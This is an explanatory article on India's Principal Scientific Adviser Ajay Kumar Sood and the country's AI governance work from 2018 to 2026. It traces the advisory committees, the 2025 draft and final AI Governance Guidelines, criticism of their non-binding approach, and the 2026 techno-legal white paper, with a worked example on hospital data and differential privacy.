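# Ajay Kumar Sood, India's Principal Scientific Adviser, and AI governance

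## The adviser's office and its first work on AI regulation, 1999 to 2024

Ajay Kumar Sood is an Indian physicist who has served since April 2022 as Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA) to the Government of India, its chief adviser on science and technology policy. AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and voluntary commitments through which a state tries to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Sood's office has contributed to AI governance in India with a concept note on regulation, an expert group that he chaired and a series of white papers, but others have made most of the decisions. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads on AI policy, and its drafting committee wrote the non-binding India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025. Since April 2026, a coordinating group under the IT minister has overseen the whole effort.

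### What the adviser can do, and who can do the rest

Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee created the post of Principal Scientific Adviser in November 1999, according to IndianMandarins' *PSA's term extended by a year* (2021). The missile engineer A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, later India's president, held it first, followed by Rajagopala Chidambaram, K. VijayRaghavan and Sood. NDTV, carrying a wire report in 2022, described the office's purpose as "pragmatic and objective advice" to the prime minister and cabinet on science, technology and innovation, with a focus on infrastructure and on economic and social sectors. This broad remit does not give the adviser power to make rules, license products, or inspect or fine companies.

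The office can bring people together and submit papers to ministers. Its Manthan platform, which matches researchers with industry and government, had produced more than 36 joint projects by September 2025, according to *Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) for India and the World* (2025), an issue of the office's magazine Vigyan Dhara. The office also publishes white papers on AI. On its web page *Artificial Intelligence*, it warns readers not to take them as its own "formal policy positions", so they do not bind anyone, including the adviser.

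Several bodies outside the PSA's office hold binding power over AI. MeitY administers the Information Technology Act of 2000, the main Indian statute on online conduct, and drafts the rules under it. Other branches of the state also send it their AI problems. In November 2024 a High Court bench hearing petitions about deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, video or audio of real people) gave the government a week to name a committee on deepfakes. *Advisory Activities*, a list from the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, describes the resulting MeitY committee, which had nine members, three of them from the ministry and none from the PSA's office. The judges wanted the committee to consult online platforms, telecom companies and victims, and then report within about three months.

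A sector regulator can go further within its own industry than a general ministry can. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, which supervises lenders and payment firms, formed a committee on the responsible use of AI in finance. According to CeRAI, the committee's terms of reference covered a framework for evaluating and monitoring AI risks, as well as the resulting compliance requirements for banks, non-bank lenders and financial technology companies.

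Like the PSA's office, NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, has no such powers. It wrote the 2018 National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence, which identified agriculture, healthcare, education, smart cities and infrastructure as the areas in which to use AI. The strategy did not directly propose any regulation.

If a bank's lending software turned down applicants unfairly, the Reserve Bank could order the bank to test or withdraw it. MeitY could change the rules on the data and digital services involved, within the limits of the statutes it administers, and NITI Aayog could write a strategy for fair lending. The PSA could bring together the bank, the regulator and computer scientists, and report their conclusions to the prime minister. The PSA's work can matter a good deal when several ministries are each responsible for part of a problem, but it is effective only if someone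 with legal authority takes the advice.

### Sood's appointment

The personnel ministry issued the order appointing Sood on 20 April 2022. According to the text quoted in Deccan Herald, the Appointments Committee of the Cabinet had approved him "for a period of three years". He succeeded VijayRaghavan, a biologist whose tenure had ended on 2 April, according to *Prof Ajay Kumar Sood* from India Science, the government's science channel. *Prof. Ajay Kumar Sood is the new Principal Scientific Advisor*, in the government science magazine Science Reporter, gives the same appointment date and term.

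Sood worked as a scientist at the Indira Gandhi Centre for Atomic Research for fifteen years before joining the physics faculty of the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru in 1988. He had earned his doctorate at IISc in 1982. His research covers graphene, nanotubes and other quantum materials, as well as soft matter such as colloids, according to IISc's *Prof Ajay K Sood appointed as Principal Scientific Adviser*. The Royal Society elected him a Fellow in 2015.

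The three-year term in the order would have ended in April 2025, but Sood has stayed in the post. IANS's *PM Modi's vision essential for science and technology growth* (2026) quoted him as the serving PSA on 27 October 2026, and Hindustan Times' *India needs long-term roadmap to accelerate commercial EVs* (2026) still gave him the title on 6 December. The government had also kept VijayRaghavan past his first term, extending his tenure by a year to 2 April 2022, as The Wire Science reported. Sood has therefore held the post through every stage of India's AI governance work since 2023.

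### How AI reached the office

AI was on the office's agenda before Sood took charge. The PSA chairs the Prime Minister's Science, Technology and Innovation Advisory Council (PM-STIAC), a body of scientists, engineers and industrialists. In October 2018, when Sood's predecessor VijayRaghavan was PSA, the council made AI one of its national missions, a short list that also included quantum technology, language translation and electric vehicles. Sood, who now chairs the council, was an ordinary member at the time, so he had some part in its early work on AI. IISER Berhampur's *Prof. Ajay Kumar Sood* dates his membership from 2018 to March 2022.

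Those early efforts had little to do with regulation. VijayRaghavan set up a task force on cybersecurity and AI under Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras. According to CeRAI, the task force aimed to make India self-reliant in developing AI-based security tools and building AI systems that resist attack. Its report listed research projects and skills to teach. This was ordinary work for a science adviser, treating AI as a capability the country lacked and could gain through funding and training.

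The wider government took a similar approach. Preeti Banzal and Tejal Agarwal, two members of the PSA's staff, recount the history in his office's magazine. The 2018 strategy was followed in 2021 by a draft on responsible AI, which contained only voluntary guidelines on transparency, accountability and fairness. In March 2021 the government took what they call a "light touch" approach to regulation. They summarise the national position up to 2025 as "pro-innovation".

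Banzal and Agarwal also trace the IndiaAI Mission back to PM-STIAC, writing that the programme was "building on" discussions in the council. This is an advisory office's account of its own influence, and the phrase could mean anything from a founding idea to an early conversation. The Mission is the national AI programme, which the Cabinet approved on 7 March 2024 and MeitY runs. It funds computing power, datasets, Indian-built models, start-ups, training and work on AI safety. The plan began with a pool of more than 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run large AI models, and by May 2025 MeitY had expanded national capacity to 34,333. The PSA's office sits on committees that monitor the programme's progress and helps to screen proposed AI models. The screening appears to concern which projects deserve public support, not which models companies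 may release.

A second strand of Indian policy, digital public infrastructure, shaped how the office came to think about rules. This is the Indian term for shared, state-backed digital systems on which government and private firms build services. Aadhaar provides identity numbers, UPI moves payments between bank accounts, and DigiLocker stores official documents. In his foreword to the magazine, Sood treats these systems as the foundation on which India can add AI. Officials also learned from them that technical design can enforce compliance. A payment app using UPI has to meet its technical specification or the app's payments do not go through, so no inspector needs to visit. People who had watched this work across a whole country would understandably want to try it on AI.

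### The concept note

The office's own first statement on the subject was a concept note titled "AI Regulation in India", which Sood summarises in the same foreword. The note stresses transparency, accountability and fairness. The office cannot write regulations itself, so in the note it asks the government to develop them, along with standards and ethical guidelines.

One of the three proposals Sood lists is a whole-of-government strategy, meaning a single coherent policy across ministries and regulators. The case for it is that different authorities in India oversee different uses of the same language model, which might answer a bank's customers, summarise a patient's records and produce a deepfake. Without coordination, a developer could face contradictory demands in one area and none in another. However, a policy that every ministry must accept tends to come slowly and to contain little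 that any of them dislikes.

The next proposal is to balance innovation with risk management. This is weak guidance because hardly anyone would disagree with it. People disagree about where the balance should fall, for instance whether a developer must show that a system is safe before release or the state should step in only after harm. Sood does not take a side on that in his summary of the note. Given the "light touch" of 2021, an official could easily have read "balance" as permission to carry on as before.

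The last proposal, on data governance, is the most distinctive. It was to include a "techno-legal framework". A techno-legal approach supplements ordinary law by using technical controls to build legal requirements into the design and operation of an AI system. It applies the logic of UPI to AI, and it became the office's signature idea.

In the foreword, Sood ties all this to technological sovereignty, which he defines as the ability to "independently develop, deploy, and regulate AI systems". He wants India to secure its digital infrastructure, protect its citizens' data and rely less on foreign technology. He treats regulation as a national capability, alongside chips and models, which helps explain why his office saw little conflict between asking for rules and promoting the industry. Critics of such arrangements usually worry that promotion will win when the two aims conflict, but an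 adviser with no enforcement duties rarely has to choose between them.

Sood gives no date for the concept note, so it is unclear whether the office pushed MeitY towards a framework for AI or supplied ideas for one that MeitY already wanted.

### The Advisory Group and its Subcommittee

MeitY began the formal work in November 2023. Banzal and Agarwal write in the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's magazine that the ministry established an Advisory Group, chaired by the PSA, to guide the development of a "comprehensive regulatory framework for AI in India". The group was to advise the government on AI governance and on which regulations India in particular needed. Sood calls it "multistakeholder", the usual term for a body that includes both officials and people outside government.

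The Advisory Group had a smaller Subcommittee to do the analysis and drafting. According to CeRAI, MeitY constituted the Subcommittee on 9 November 2023 to analyse gaps and recommend a comprehensive framework for governing AI. Ravindran chaired it and was also a member of the Advisory Group. Sood chaired the Advisory Group, though another article in his office's own magazine describes the Subcommittee's report as if he had chaired the Subcommittee.

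The order to analyse gaps shaped the work. A gap analysis starts from existing law. The analyst takes a harm, such as a deepfake or a biased hiring tool, asks which statute covers it and which authority can act, and records whatever is left uncovered. This suits a country that already has laws on online conduct, data protection and consumer rights, and it keeps a committee from inventing offences that the criminal code already contains. It also makes the committee more likely to recommend narrow fixes than to ask whether AI needs a statute or regulator of its own. The words "comprehensive framework" left room for that question, but the method did not encourage it.

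Ravindran had led the PSA's earlier task force on cybersecurity, and he went on to sit on the Reserve Bank's committee on AI in finance and on MeitY's deepfakes committee. In July 2025 MeitY would put him in charge of drafting the final Guidelines. Having one expert who knows what each committee is doing is an easy and effective way for the government to keep its ministries and regulators consistent. But bodies that look independent may then share the same assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

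The final decision lay with MeitY, not the PSA. The Subcommittee wrote the report, the Advisory Group under Sood guided the work and advised MeitY, and MeitY, which had created both bodies, could adopt, change or ignore the advice. The Subcommittee's draft report came out in January 2025, fourteen months after MeitY had set the Subcommittee to work.

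## The draft report and the national guidelines, 2025

MeitY released the Subcommittee's report, "AI Governance Guidelines Development", for public comment on 6 January 2025. By November, a different committee had turned it into the India AI Governance Guidelines, which are noticeably more favourable to industry.

### The January draft

In *India’s AI Governance Guidelines Report* (2025), Sriya Sridhar, who teaches at a law school in Chennai, noted that the Subcommittee's members repeatedly called minimising harm the "core focus" of regulation. She thought this brought India closer to the European Union's AI Act, a statute that puts binding duties on risky systems, than to the more permissive British approach. She could not tell whether the members wanted a statute for India.

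They adopted eight principles, drawing on those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and Indian industry bodies. The list in Independent Directors Databank (2025) includes "do no harm" and "digital by design governance", which closely resembles the techno-legal idea in the PSA's concept note. The members wanted regulators to apply the principles throughout an AI system's life cycle, because different people cause different problems at different stages. For instance, a developer may train a diagnostic model on unrepresentative scans, or a hospital may use a good model on patients it was never meant for.

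The Subcommittee also considered whether to regulate AI by entity or by activity. Under entity-based regulation, a company needs a licence or authorisation to build or supply AI, whatever its customers do with it. Under activity-based regulation, the rules depend on how the AI is used, so a bank that uses a language model to score loan applicants must follow lending rules, while a games studio using the same model need not. The Subcommittee thought it better to start with activity-based regulation, but left open the possibility of combining the two.

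Its modest practical proposals included a permanent committee to coordinate ministries and regulators, a Technical Secretariat to support it, and a national database of AI incidents, according to Storyboard18's *Govt panel report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) and the National Bureau of Asian Research (2025). The members also wanted companies to make voluntary commitments. Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings, also lists a proposed sub-group on the Digital India Act, the government's planned replacement for the Information Technology Act of 2000.

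Sridhar liked much of this but doubted that the parts were consistent. Companies work out their own conduct under broad principles, whereas under licensing a regulator decides what they may do, and the Subcommittee had not explained how it would move from principles to licensing. She also thought that relying on voluntary commitments could weaken the other measures. More specifically, she complained that the members had barely considered the use of personal data to train AI models.

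### The consultation

MeitY first gave the public until 27 January 2025 to comment, but the consultation closed on 27 February, according to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal. More than 2,500 submissions came from government bodies, universities, think tanks, industry associations, companies and individuals. That total comes from the annexures to MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which don't break down what the respondents wanted.

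In one of the public responses, the Internet Governance Project (2025), an academic group, objected to the term "AI" and preferred "advanced machine learning". It pointed out that such applications have existed for thirty years and that many of the worries about them apply to digital technology in general. On that view, a government should be slow to write special rules for AI.

DSCI, an Indian industry body for data protection, asked for a risk-based framework with stricter oversight of high-risk uses and more freedom for the rest, citing the EU's AI Act as a model. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group, wanted binding duties for high-risk systems and stronger protection against surveillance and discrimination, according to The Wire. Both groups wanted stricter rules for high-risk systems, although industry bodies and civil-liberties groups rarely agree on technology regulation.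 The total number of submissions doesn't show whether the others leaned the same way.

### The Drafting committee

In July 2025 MeitY formed a new committee, again chaired by Ravindran, to review the comments and write the final text. Abhishek Singh, the MeitY official who ran the IndiaAI Mission, said at the launch that AI was changing quickly and the ministry wanted a second group to refine the draft.

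The committee had eleven listed members, none of them from the PSA's office. Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog and Sharad Sharma of iSPIRT, a technology think tank, had served on the Subcommittee with Ravindran. Singh and three colleagues came from MeitY or its IndiaAI Mission, and another official came from the telecommunications department. The rest were the lawyer Rahul Matthan, the policy specialist Amlan Mohanty and Kalika Bali, a Microsoft researcher who also advised IndiaAI.

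Its terms of reference included promoting innovation and adoption, "ease of doing business" and the competitiveness of Indian firms, alongside reducing risk. These terms probably do not explain the friendlier tone of the final text, because the annexure gives the same terms for the Subcommittee, which had written a more cautious report. The change more likely came from the new members, the submissions or the ministry's own preferences, but the public record does not show which.

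### What the committee recommended

The Guidelines have four parts, covering principles, recommendations, an action plan and practical advice for companies and regulators. The committee adapted its seven principles, which it calls sutras, from an August 2025 report by the Reserve Bank of India's committee on AI in finance. The sutras are trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandable by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability.

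Most governments could accept six of these principles, but "Innovation over restraint" ranks one good above another. The committee qualifies it heavily, saying that *responsible* innovation should come before caution "all other things being equal". Read literally, the principle applies only when other considerations are balanced, so a regulator who finds a serious risk can reasonably say that they are not. Officials under pressure to approve a product may remember the slogan better than the qualification.

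The recommendations fall under six pillars. Two of them, infrastructure and capacity building, are meant to increase the use of AI through cheaper computing power, better datasets, and training for citizens and officials. The other four (policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability, and institutions) are meant to control it. The institutions include a new coordinating group, but sector regulators keep their enforcement powers.

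The committee judged that India does not need a separate AI law "at this stage" because existing law already covers many of the risks. For instance, someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake can face charges under the Information Technology Act and the criminal code, and a company that trains a model on personal data without consent may breach the 2023 data protection statute. Where existing law falls short, the committee prefers targeted amendments over a new statute.

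The committee illustrates this approach with an example from medicine. The Pre-Conception and Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act bans doctors from revealing the sex of a foetus, because some families abort girls. AI models can now analyse radiology images, and someone could misuse one to find out the sex, so the committee wants the government to review the Act with these models in mind. It does not specify a gap, but the Act was built around clinics, scanning machines and the people who operate them, and a family might instead upload an ordinary scan to software run by a company abroad. A short amendment could cover that case, which a general AI law might well miss because its drafters would have to think of prenatal scans among thousands of other uses.

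The method looks weaker on discrimination. For biased AI hiring tools, the committee lists the Code on Wages and statutes that protect disabled people, transgender people and members of Scheduled Castes and Tribes. Each covers particular groups or grounds, so an applicant whom the software rejects because of her postcode might have no protection under any of them. The committee calls its list illustrative, and she may have other legal options. Still, a general law could close this kind of gap, while a series of small amendments could leave it open for years.

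The committee was more definite about the Information Technology Act. Section 79 protects "intermediaries", which include telecom companies, search engines and cyber cafes, from liability for what other people post. To keep the protection, they must not initiate the transmission, choose its recipient or modify its content. A chatbot composes its own answers, so the committee doubted that the protection would extend to many AI systems. It wants Parliament to amend the Act to specify how the law classifies developers, deployers and users, and what obligations each has.

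The committee proposed a graded system of liability, in which responsibility depends on an actor's function, the level of risk and the care it took. A lender that tested its scoring model for bias and kept checking the results would presumably be less liable than one that used the model without testing or monitoring it. This is sensible, and courts in many countries already reason about negligence in roughly this way. But the committee set no tiers or penalties and did not say who bears the loss when everyone has taken reasonable care and an AI system still does damage. It left "clear liability regimes" as a task for the action plan.

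Until then, the committee would rely mostly on voluntary measures such as industry codes, technical standards, transparency reports and self-certification. It suggests offering companies that adopt them public recognition, technical help or access to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials in which a regulator relaxes some of the usual rules. Regulators could later make some of these measures mandatory. The committee also advises regulators to avoid compulsory approvals and licences "unless deemed necessary".

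The action plan has three stages:

- **Short term:** set up the new institutions, develop an Indian way of classifying AI risks, find the gaps in the law and persuade companies to adopt voluntary commitments.
- **Medium term:** publish common standards, open the incident database, amend laws where needed and try out sandboxes in high-risk fields.
- **Long term:** keep the framework under review and adopt new laws if new risks or capabilities call for them.

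The stages have no dates. The closest thing to a deadline is a remark that MeitY "may publish" a compliance schedule for the accountability measures in the next nine to twelve months.

### How much changed

In its launch report, carried by LexisNexis as *India’s new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), The Hindu called the final text "a significantly changed revision" of the January framework. Its reporter found that the emphasis had moved from minimising risk to promoting innovation with guardrails, and that the text no longer drew as heavily on work by the OECD and NITI Aayog. The law firm AZB & Partners saw more continuity, describing the Guidelines in *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025) as building on the draft and putting its recommendations into operation.

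The Hindu is right about the change in emphasis. In the January draft, the purpose of regulation was to limit harm. In November, the committee described the "primary goal at this stage" as using AI for growth, inclusive development, resilience and competitiveness, and treated risk as something to manage while pursuing that goal. "Do no harm" is no longer among the principles. The claim about the OECD is true of the principles, which now come from the Reserve Bank's committee, but the drafters still used the OECD's definition of an AI incident.

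The guidelines also softened the options for regulation. The Subcommittee had preferred to start with sector rules, but it treated licensing as a legitimate tool that India might combine with them. The Drafting committee kept the preference for regulating uses and told regulators to avoid licensing by default. It also dropped the proposed sub-group on the Digital India Act and recommended amending the existing Information Technology Act instead.

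The proposed institutions and measures changed much less. The guidelines kept the coordinating body, the incident database and the voluntary commitments. They dropped the Technical Secretariat, but gave much of its intended work to the AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up in the meantime to test AI systems and research their risks. The committee also added that regulators would run local incident databases that feed the national one, and that companies could report their own failures without fear of penalties.

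Some of the additions addressed criticism of the draft. Sridhar had complained that the draft omitted training data. In the final text, the committee raised but did not settle the questions of whether developers may train models on publicly available personal data and how consent should work. It went further on copyright, favouring letting developers mine text and data for training, with protections for rights holders, but deferred to another government committee already working on the subject.

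The Hindu's description fits the purpose of the November guidelines better than their contents. Neither the January proposals nor the guidelines imposed any duties on companies, though by November the government seemed keener for companies to go ahead with AI.

### Sood's part in the Guidelines

The first annexure to the Guidelines traces the work from the Advisory Group under the PSA to the Subcommittee and its draft, then states that the Drafting committee, which MeitY appointed, "has prepared this report". The launch release, Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025), also names Ravindran's committee as the drafters. Some outlets have instead credited Sood's office with preparing the Guidelines, because his name is on the preface and he unveiled them on 5 November 2025.

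Sood chaired the group that guided the first draft, and endorsed and launched the final text. He may have influenced the drafting informally, since he knew several of the people involved and two senior members of his staff attended the launch, but nothing published shows that he wrote or approved particular recommendations. Only the preface is certainly his. In it he presents the techno-legal approach as central to India's method, with voluntary measures in support. The committee recommended techno-legal measures more cautiously, "where appropriate", to back up laws and policies.

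At the launch, Sood said that the simple principle defining "the spirit of the framework" was "Do No Harm". He also spoke of sandboxes for innovation, reducing risk within a flexible system, and the IndiaAI Mission as an inspiration to other countries, especially in the Global South. Newspapers and broadcasters repeated the phrase "Do No Harm", and some reported it as a core element of the Guidelines, though it was a principle from the January draft, which his Advisory Group had overseen. Sood may have been summarising the safety principle in a memorable way, but the phrase made the document sound more cautious than its third principle, "innovation over restraint", supports. A developer in doubt would hold back under "do no harm" but would have more reason to proceed under the third principle.

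### The dispute over light regulation

Critics mostly object that the Guidelines are not binding. In an interview for Murali Krishnan's *India charts its own course on AI regulation* (2025), the cybersecurity specialist Pawan Duggal said that companies face no legal consequences for ignoring them, and he called for a dedicated AI law. The government's representatives do not dispute that the Guidelines are non-binding. Ravindran said the committee had avoided the word "regulation" because it did not want the document to be seen as something that "throttles AI adoption in India". S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, spoke of a "conscious and deliberate approach of not leading with regulation", and said that the government would act quickly if the need for a law became urgent.

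Amber Sinha, in *India’s New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing* (2025), was harsher and accused the committee of shifting responsibility to others. Sinha wrote that the committee blamed weak and unpredictable enforcement of existing laws but offered almost nothing to improve it. The objection is serious because the case for doing without an AI law depends on someone enforcing the laws India already has. The committee could reply that it recommended guidance on how those laws apply, training for regulators and police, and a coordinating body. These measures would help an authority that wants to act, but would do little about one that is short of staff or reluctant to confront a large company or another arm of the state.

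The Internet Freedom Foundation worries most about the state's own use of AI. The Wire criticises the Guidelines for creating no enforceable obligations, even for high-risk uses in welfare and policing. If a faulty system cuts someone off from food rations, they cannot switch to a competitor, so the market pressure and reputational incentives that might discipline a private company do not work here. The committee recommended human oversight in sensitive sectors and accessible ways for people to complain, but a department could ignore this advice without breaking any rule.

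Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, a research firm, told Murali Krishnan that the committee took too narrow a view of risk. She cited job losses and psychological and environmental harm, and said the committee did not discuss market concentration. She overstated the last point, because the committee names market concentration as a systemic risk. It also discusses the effects of recommendation algorithms on children's mental development. But it proposes very little to deal with either problem, so her criticism has some merit.

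The government gave its fullest answer on 19 December 2025, when Jitin Prasada, the junior minister for electronics and IT, told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". He described the approach as proportionate to risk and based on evidence, with sector regulators responsible for enforcement. His statement, published in the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), also confirms that the Guidelines create no statutory audits, appeals or oversight bodies.

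Prasada's claim holds only in a limited sense, because the Guidelines are not binding and cannot forbid anyone to deploy a product. The committee wrote that high-risk applications in fields such as health and finance "may require additional safeguards", but it left the classification of risks for later, so in December 2025 a company could not look up whether its product counted as high-risk. The restrictions on such a product come from the existing law of its sector. The Reserve Bank's power over lending software, for example, is older than the Guidelines. In a sector with a weak regulator, or none, Prasada's assurance is much less reliable.

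The government has been more willing to impose rules on deepfakes. When the Guidelines came out, MeitY was already consulting on compulsory labels for AI-generated content on social media. The labels would cover at least a tenth of an image or of an audio clip's length. By February 2026, the government had new rules on such content, with faster takedowns, which Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) lists among existing safeguards. This supports both Krishnan's assurance that the state can move quickly and Sinha's suspicion that it does so mainly on politically sensitive issues.

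On 30 March 2026 Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology went further, recommending that the government explore a comprehensive law against the misuse of AI, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*. The committee noted that the Digital India Act, which the Subcommittee had expected to work on, was still being prepared.

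## The techno-legal white paper and its method, December 2025 to March 2026

Sood's office released the white paper "Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework" on 23 January 2026, two months before the parliamentary committee asked for a comprehensive law. The paper was the office's fullest account of how software could help enforce India's existing laws.

### From a phrase to a white paper

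By then the idea had been in Indian AI policy for at least a year. It appeared in the January 2025 draft as "digital by design governance". At a roundtable in Paris on 10 February 2025, Sood listed a techno-legal framework among India's priorities for global AI policy, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Second India-France AI Policy Roundtable* (2025).

In an article of 15 January 2025, Rahul Matthan, the lawyer whom MeitY later appointed to the Drafting committee, questioned whether technical tools could establish chains of liability. Such a chain would reliably record which company is answerable when an AI system does harm. Volunteers at the think tank iSPIRT replied that September in *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation*. Matthan's presence on the committee may help explain why the Guidelines recommend techno-legal measures only "where appropriate", though ordinary caution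 could also explain it.

On 22 December 2025 Sood chaired a roundtable on techno-legal regulation in New Delhi, an official lead-up event to the India AI Impact Summit of 2026. His office organised it with iSPIRT and the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, according to Bhat's *High-Level Roundtable on Techno-Legal AI Regulation*. AI Spectrum India's *India charts techno legal path for responsible AI governance* lists among the participants Preeti Banzal from Sood's staff, Kavita Bhatia from MeitY, Balaraman Ravindran, and Hari Subramanian, an iSPIRT volunteer who also runs the company Niti AI. Sood told them that India was ready for the approach and should build accountability, transparency, privacy and cybersecurity into AI systems from the start. He also asked them to evaluate "all plausible ways" of doing so, according to Free Press Journal's *India Ready To Adopt Techno-Legal Approach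 To AI Governance*. The known participants were mostly people who already favoured the idea, and iSPIRT had designed the main technology on offer.

The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, made the same case at a global summit in January. He argued that law alone cannot govern the digital age and said India would pair it with home-grown tools whose results courts could admit as evidence (Patel, 2026, *India adopts 'techno-legal' approach to regulate AI, minister says*). Sood's office released its paper within days.

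### The case for building rules into systems

The office starts by arguing that ordinary regulators, who write detailed orders and punish breaches, will usually act too late because AI systems adapt, change quickly, cross borders and are hard to inspect. Next IAS's *Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework* (2026), a summary for civil-service examination candidates, gives the office's view that India's existing statutes provide baseline protection but that Parliament did not design them for risks across an AI system's life.

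DT Next's *Flagging governance risks* reported the office's warning that India's ability to govern AI remains fragmented and reactive, and that deployment will probably keep outpacing safeguards until the new mechanisms work at scale. This warning is in tension with the Guidelines, which two months earlier had relied on existing law to cover many of the same risks.

In *Top 14 Insights from “Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance”*, the law firm AMLEGALS lists the four "pillars" of the proposed remedy: standard automated checks, audit trails that make accountability measurable, cheap compliance through public infrastructure, and readiness for future technology. The office applies them at five stages of an AI system's life: data collection, protection of data in use, training and model assessment, safe inference, and trusted agents.

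### One hospital model, five stages

For example, several hospitals might want to train a model to find brain tumours in MRI scans. iSPIRT has built a demonstration of a similar project and describes it in *DEPA-Training*.

At the collection stage, a hospital might hand over scans that patients provided only for their own treatment. India's 2023 data protection law generally requires consent for a specified purpose and limits the data to what that purpose needs. The Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) records this consent in a file that software can read, stating the purpose, the duration and the data covered. A program can then reject any scan whose permission has expired or covers only treatment. iSPIRT conceived DEPA in 2016, and since 2021 Indians have used a version of it to send their bank records to lenders.

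The next danger is that someone copies the scans while a computer is working on them. Encryption protects files in storage and in transit, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them before it can train a model on them. The statute requires reasonable security safeguards. For this, DEPA uses a "confidential clean room", a sealed computing environment whose hardware hides the data even from the machine's operator. The hardware also signs a statement of which program is running, and each hospital releases its decryption key only if that program matches the one in its electronic contract with the developer. AMLEGALS also lists homomorphic encryption, which calculates on data without decrypting them. It is far slower, so the hospitals would probably prefer the clean room.

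Training creates a different risk, because a model can memorise its examples. Someone with access to the finished model might work out that a particular patient's scan was in the training data, and hence that she was treated for a tumour. The hospitals' duty to protect her data doesn't end when training does. The white paper promotes differential privacy as one control. It limits how much any one person's record can affect the result. A training procedure M has this property, with privacy parameter ε, if

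Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S]

for every set of possible outcomes S and every two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's record. In practice, developers cap each patient's influence on each training step and then add random noise.

Let S be the outcomes in which an outsider examines the model and concludes that the patient took part. If the chance of this is 1% without her record, then at ε = 1 adding her record can raise it to at most e × 1%, or about 2.7%. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but needs more noise. At ε = 0.1 the limit is about 1.1%, while at ε = 8 it is above 100% and so doesn't restrict the chance of this outcome.

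The guarantee also weakens each time the data is used. If the hospitals train two models on the same patients at ε = 1 each, the combined ε can reach 2, which raises the ceiling to about 7.4%. Engineers therefore set a limit on the total ε, called a "privacy budget", and stop when they reach it. They also have to decide what counts as one record. If each scan counts separately and a patient contributed five, her protection weakens to ε = 5, which again gives no guarantee for a 1% outcome.

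Before releasing the model, the hospitals must also check whether it works equally well for different patients. Next IAS names several Indian audit tools, among them Nishpaksh for fairness and ParakhAI, which lets the people affected take part in the audit. The legal duty to make this check is less complete, as it is for hiring software.

Inference means running the finished model on new cases. A clinic might give it the wrong kind of scan, or use similar software to find out the sex of a foetus, which Indian law forbids. Doctors also owe patients reasonable care and can't pass on the software's results unchecked. DSCI's *Summary of Office of PSA's Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance* (2026) lists an AI firewall, which filters what enters and leaves a model, among the white paper's tools. Such a firewall could reject prenatal images and hold back a low-confidence diagnosis until a radiologist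 has seen it.

Finally, the hospitals might connect the model to an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as booking a follow-up scan or sending a report to an insurer. The agent could send the wrong file, or send the right file to a company the patient never approved. Under the data protection statute, the hospital remains responsible for processing done on its behalf. Engineers can give the agent its own identity and narrow permissions, require a person to approve important steps, and keep a log that nobody can alter without detection. In iSPIRT's design, the log records who acted, when and with which model, but not the medical content.

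### Which duties become checks

iSPIRT's volunteers argue that engineers can automate any rule that is unambiguous and computable. Several duties in the hospital example qualify. Software can tell whether a consent record has expired, whether the approved program is running, how much of the privacy budget remains and whether a log entry exists. It can do this for millions of scans, which matters in a country that, as the volunteers point out, doesn't have thousands of judges to hear cases about AI harm. For this kind of duty the techno-legal approach is plainly better than a rulebook and an occasional inspection.

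But a check tests the record, which may be poor evidence of what happened. A valid consent file shows that someone agreed on a screen. A person still has to judge whether a frightened patient understood what she was agreeing to.

Fairness is harder still. iSPIRT says its system would enforce only "specific, measurable requirements that regulators and courts have already defined". For instance, it would compare the patients in a dataset with a regulator's baseline and correct any imbalance. Many uses of AI in India have no such baseline, and choosing one is contentious. If a tumour is more common in older patients than in younger ones, an imperfect model generally cannot miss the same share of tumours, raise false alarms at the same rate and give equally reliable positive results for both groups at once. A doctor, regulator or court has to decide which error matters more, and a program can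 then apply that decision consistently.

"Reasonable" security and due diligence raise a similar problem, because what is reasonable depends on the danger, the cost and what others in the field were doing. *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation 2.0*, from the think tank iSPIRT, advises governments to require outcomes, such as preserving privacy, and leave the technique to developers. This keeps the rules from becoming obsolete, but "preserve privacy" isn't computable until someone picks a value of ε. If the regulator doesn't pick it, the developer does, and in effect decides its own legal obligations. iSPIRT's answer is regular audits and well-defined, periodically reviewed metrics, which would help if the auditors were independent and could challenge the chosen value of ε.

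On liability, iSPIRT has moved some way towards Matthan's position. Its volunteers accept that technology may not be suited to assigning blame by itself, and instead offer tamper-proof logs as evidence for courts. This claim is more modest and more convincing. A log could show that the hospital ran an outdated version of the model, and a judge could then decide whether this was negligent.

More damagingly, the volunteers concede that present technology may be unable to guarantee in advance that AI developers use data only for the agreed purpose, or collect no more than they need. They think engineers can build tests that detect violations afterwards. The office's main argument for the techno-legal approach was that ordinary enforcement comes after the harm. But for these two duties, which are central to data protection, technical enforcement may also come after the harm, though probably sooner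 than a court would act.

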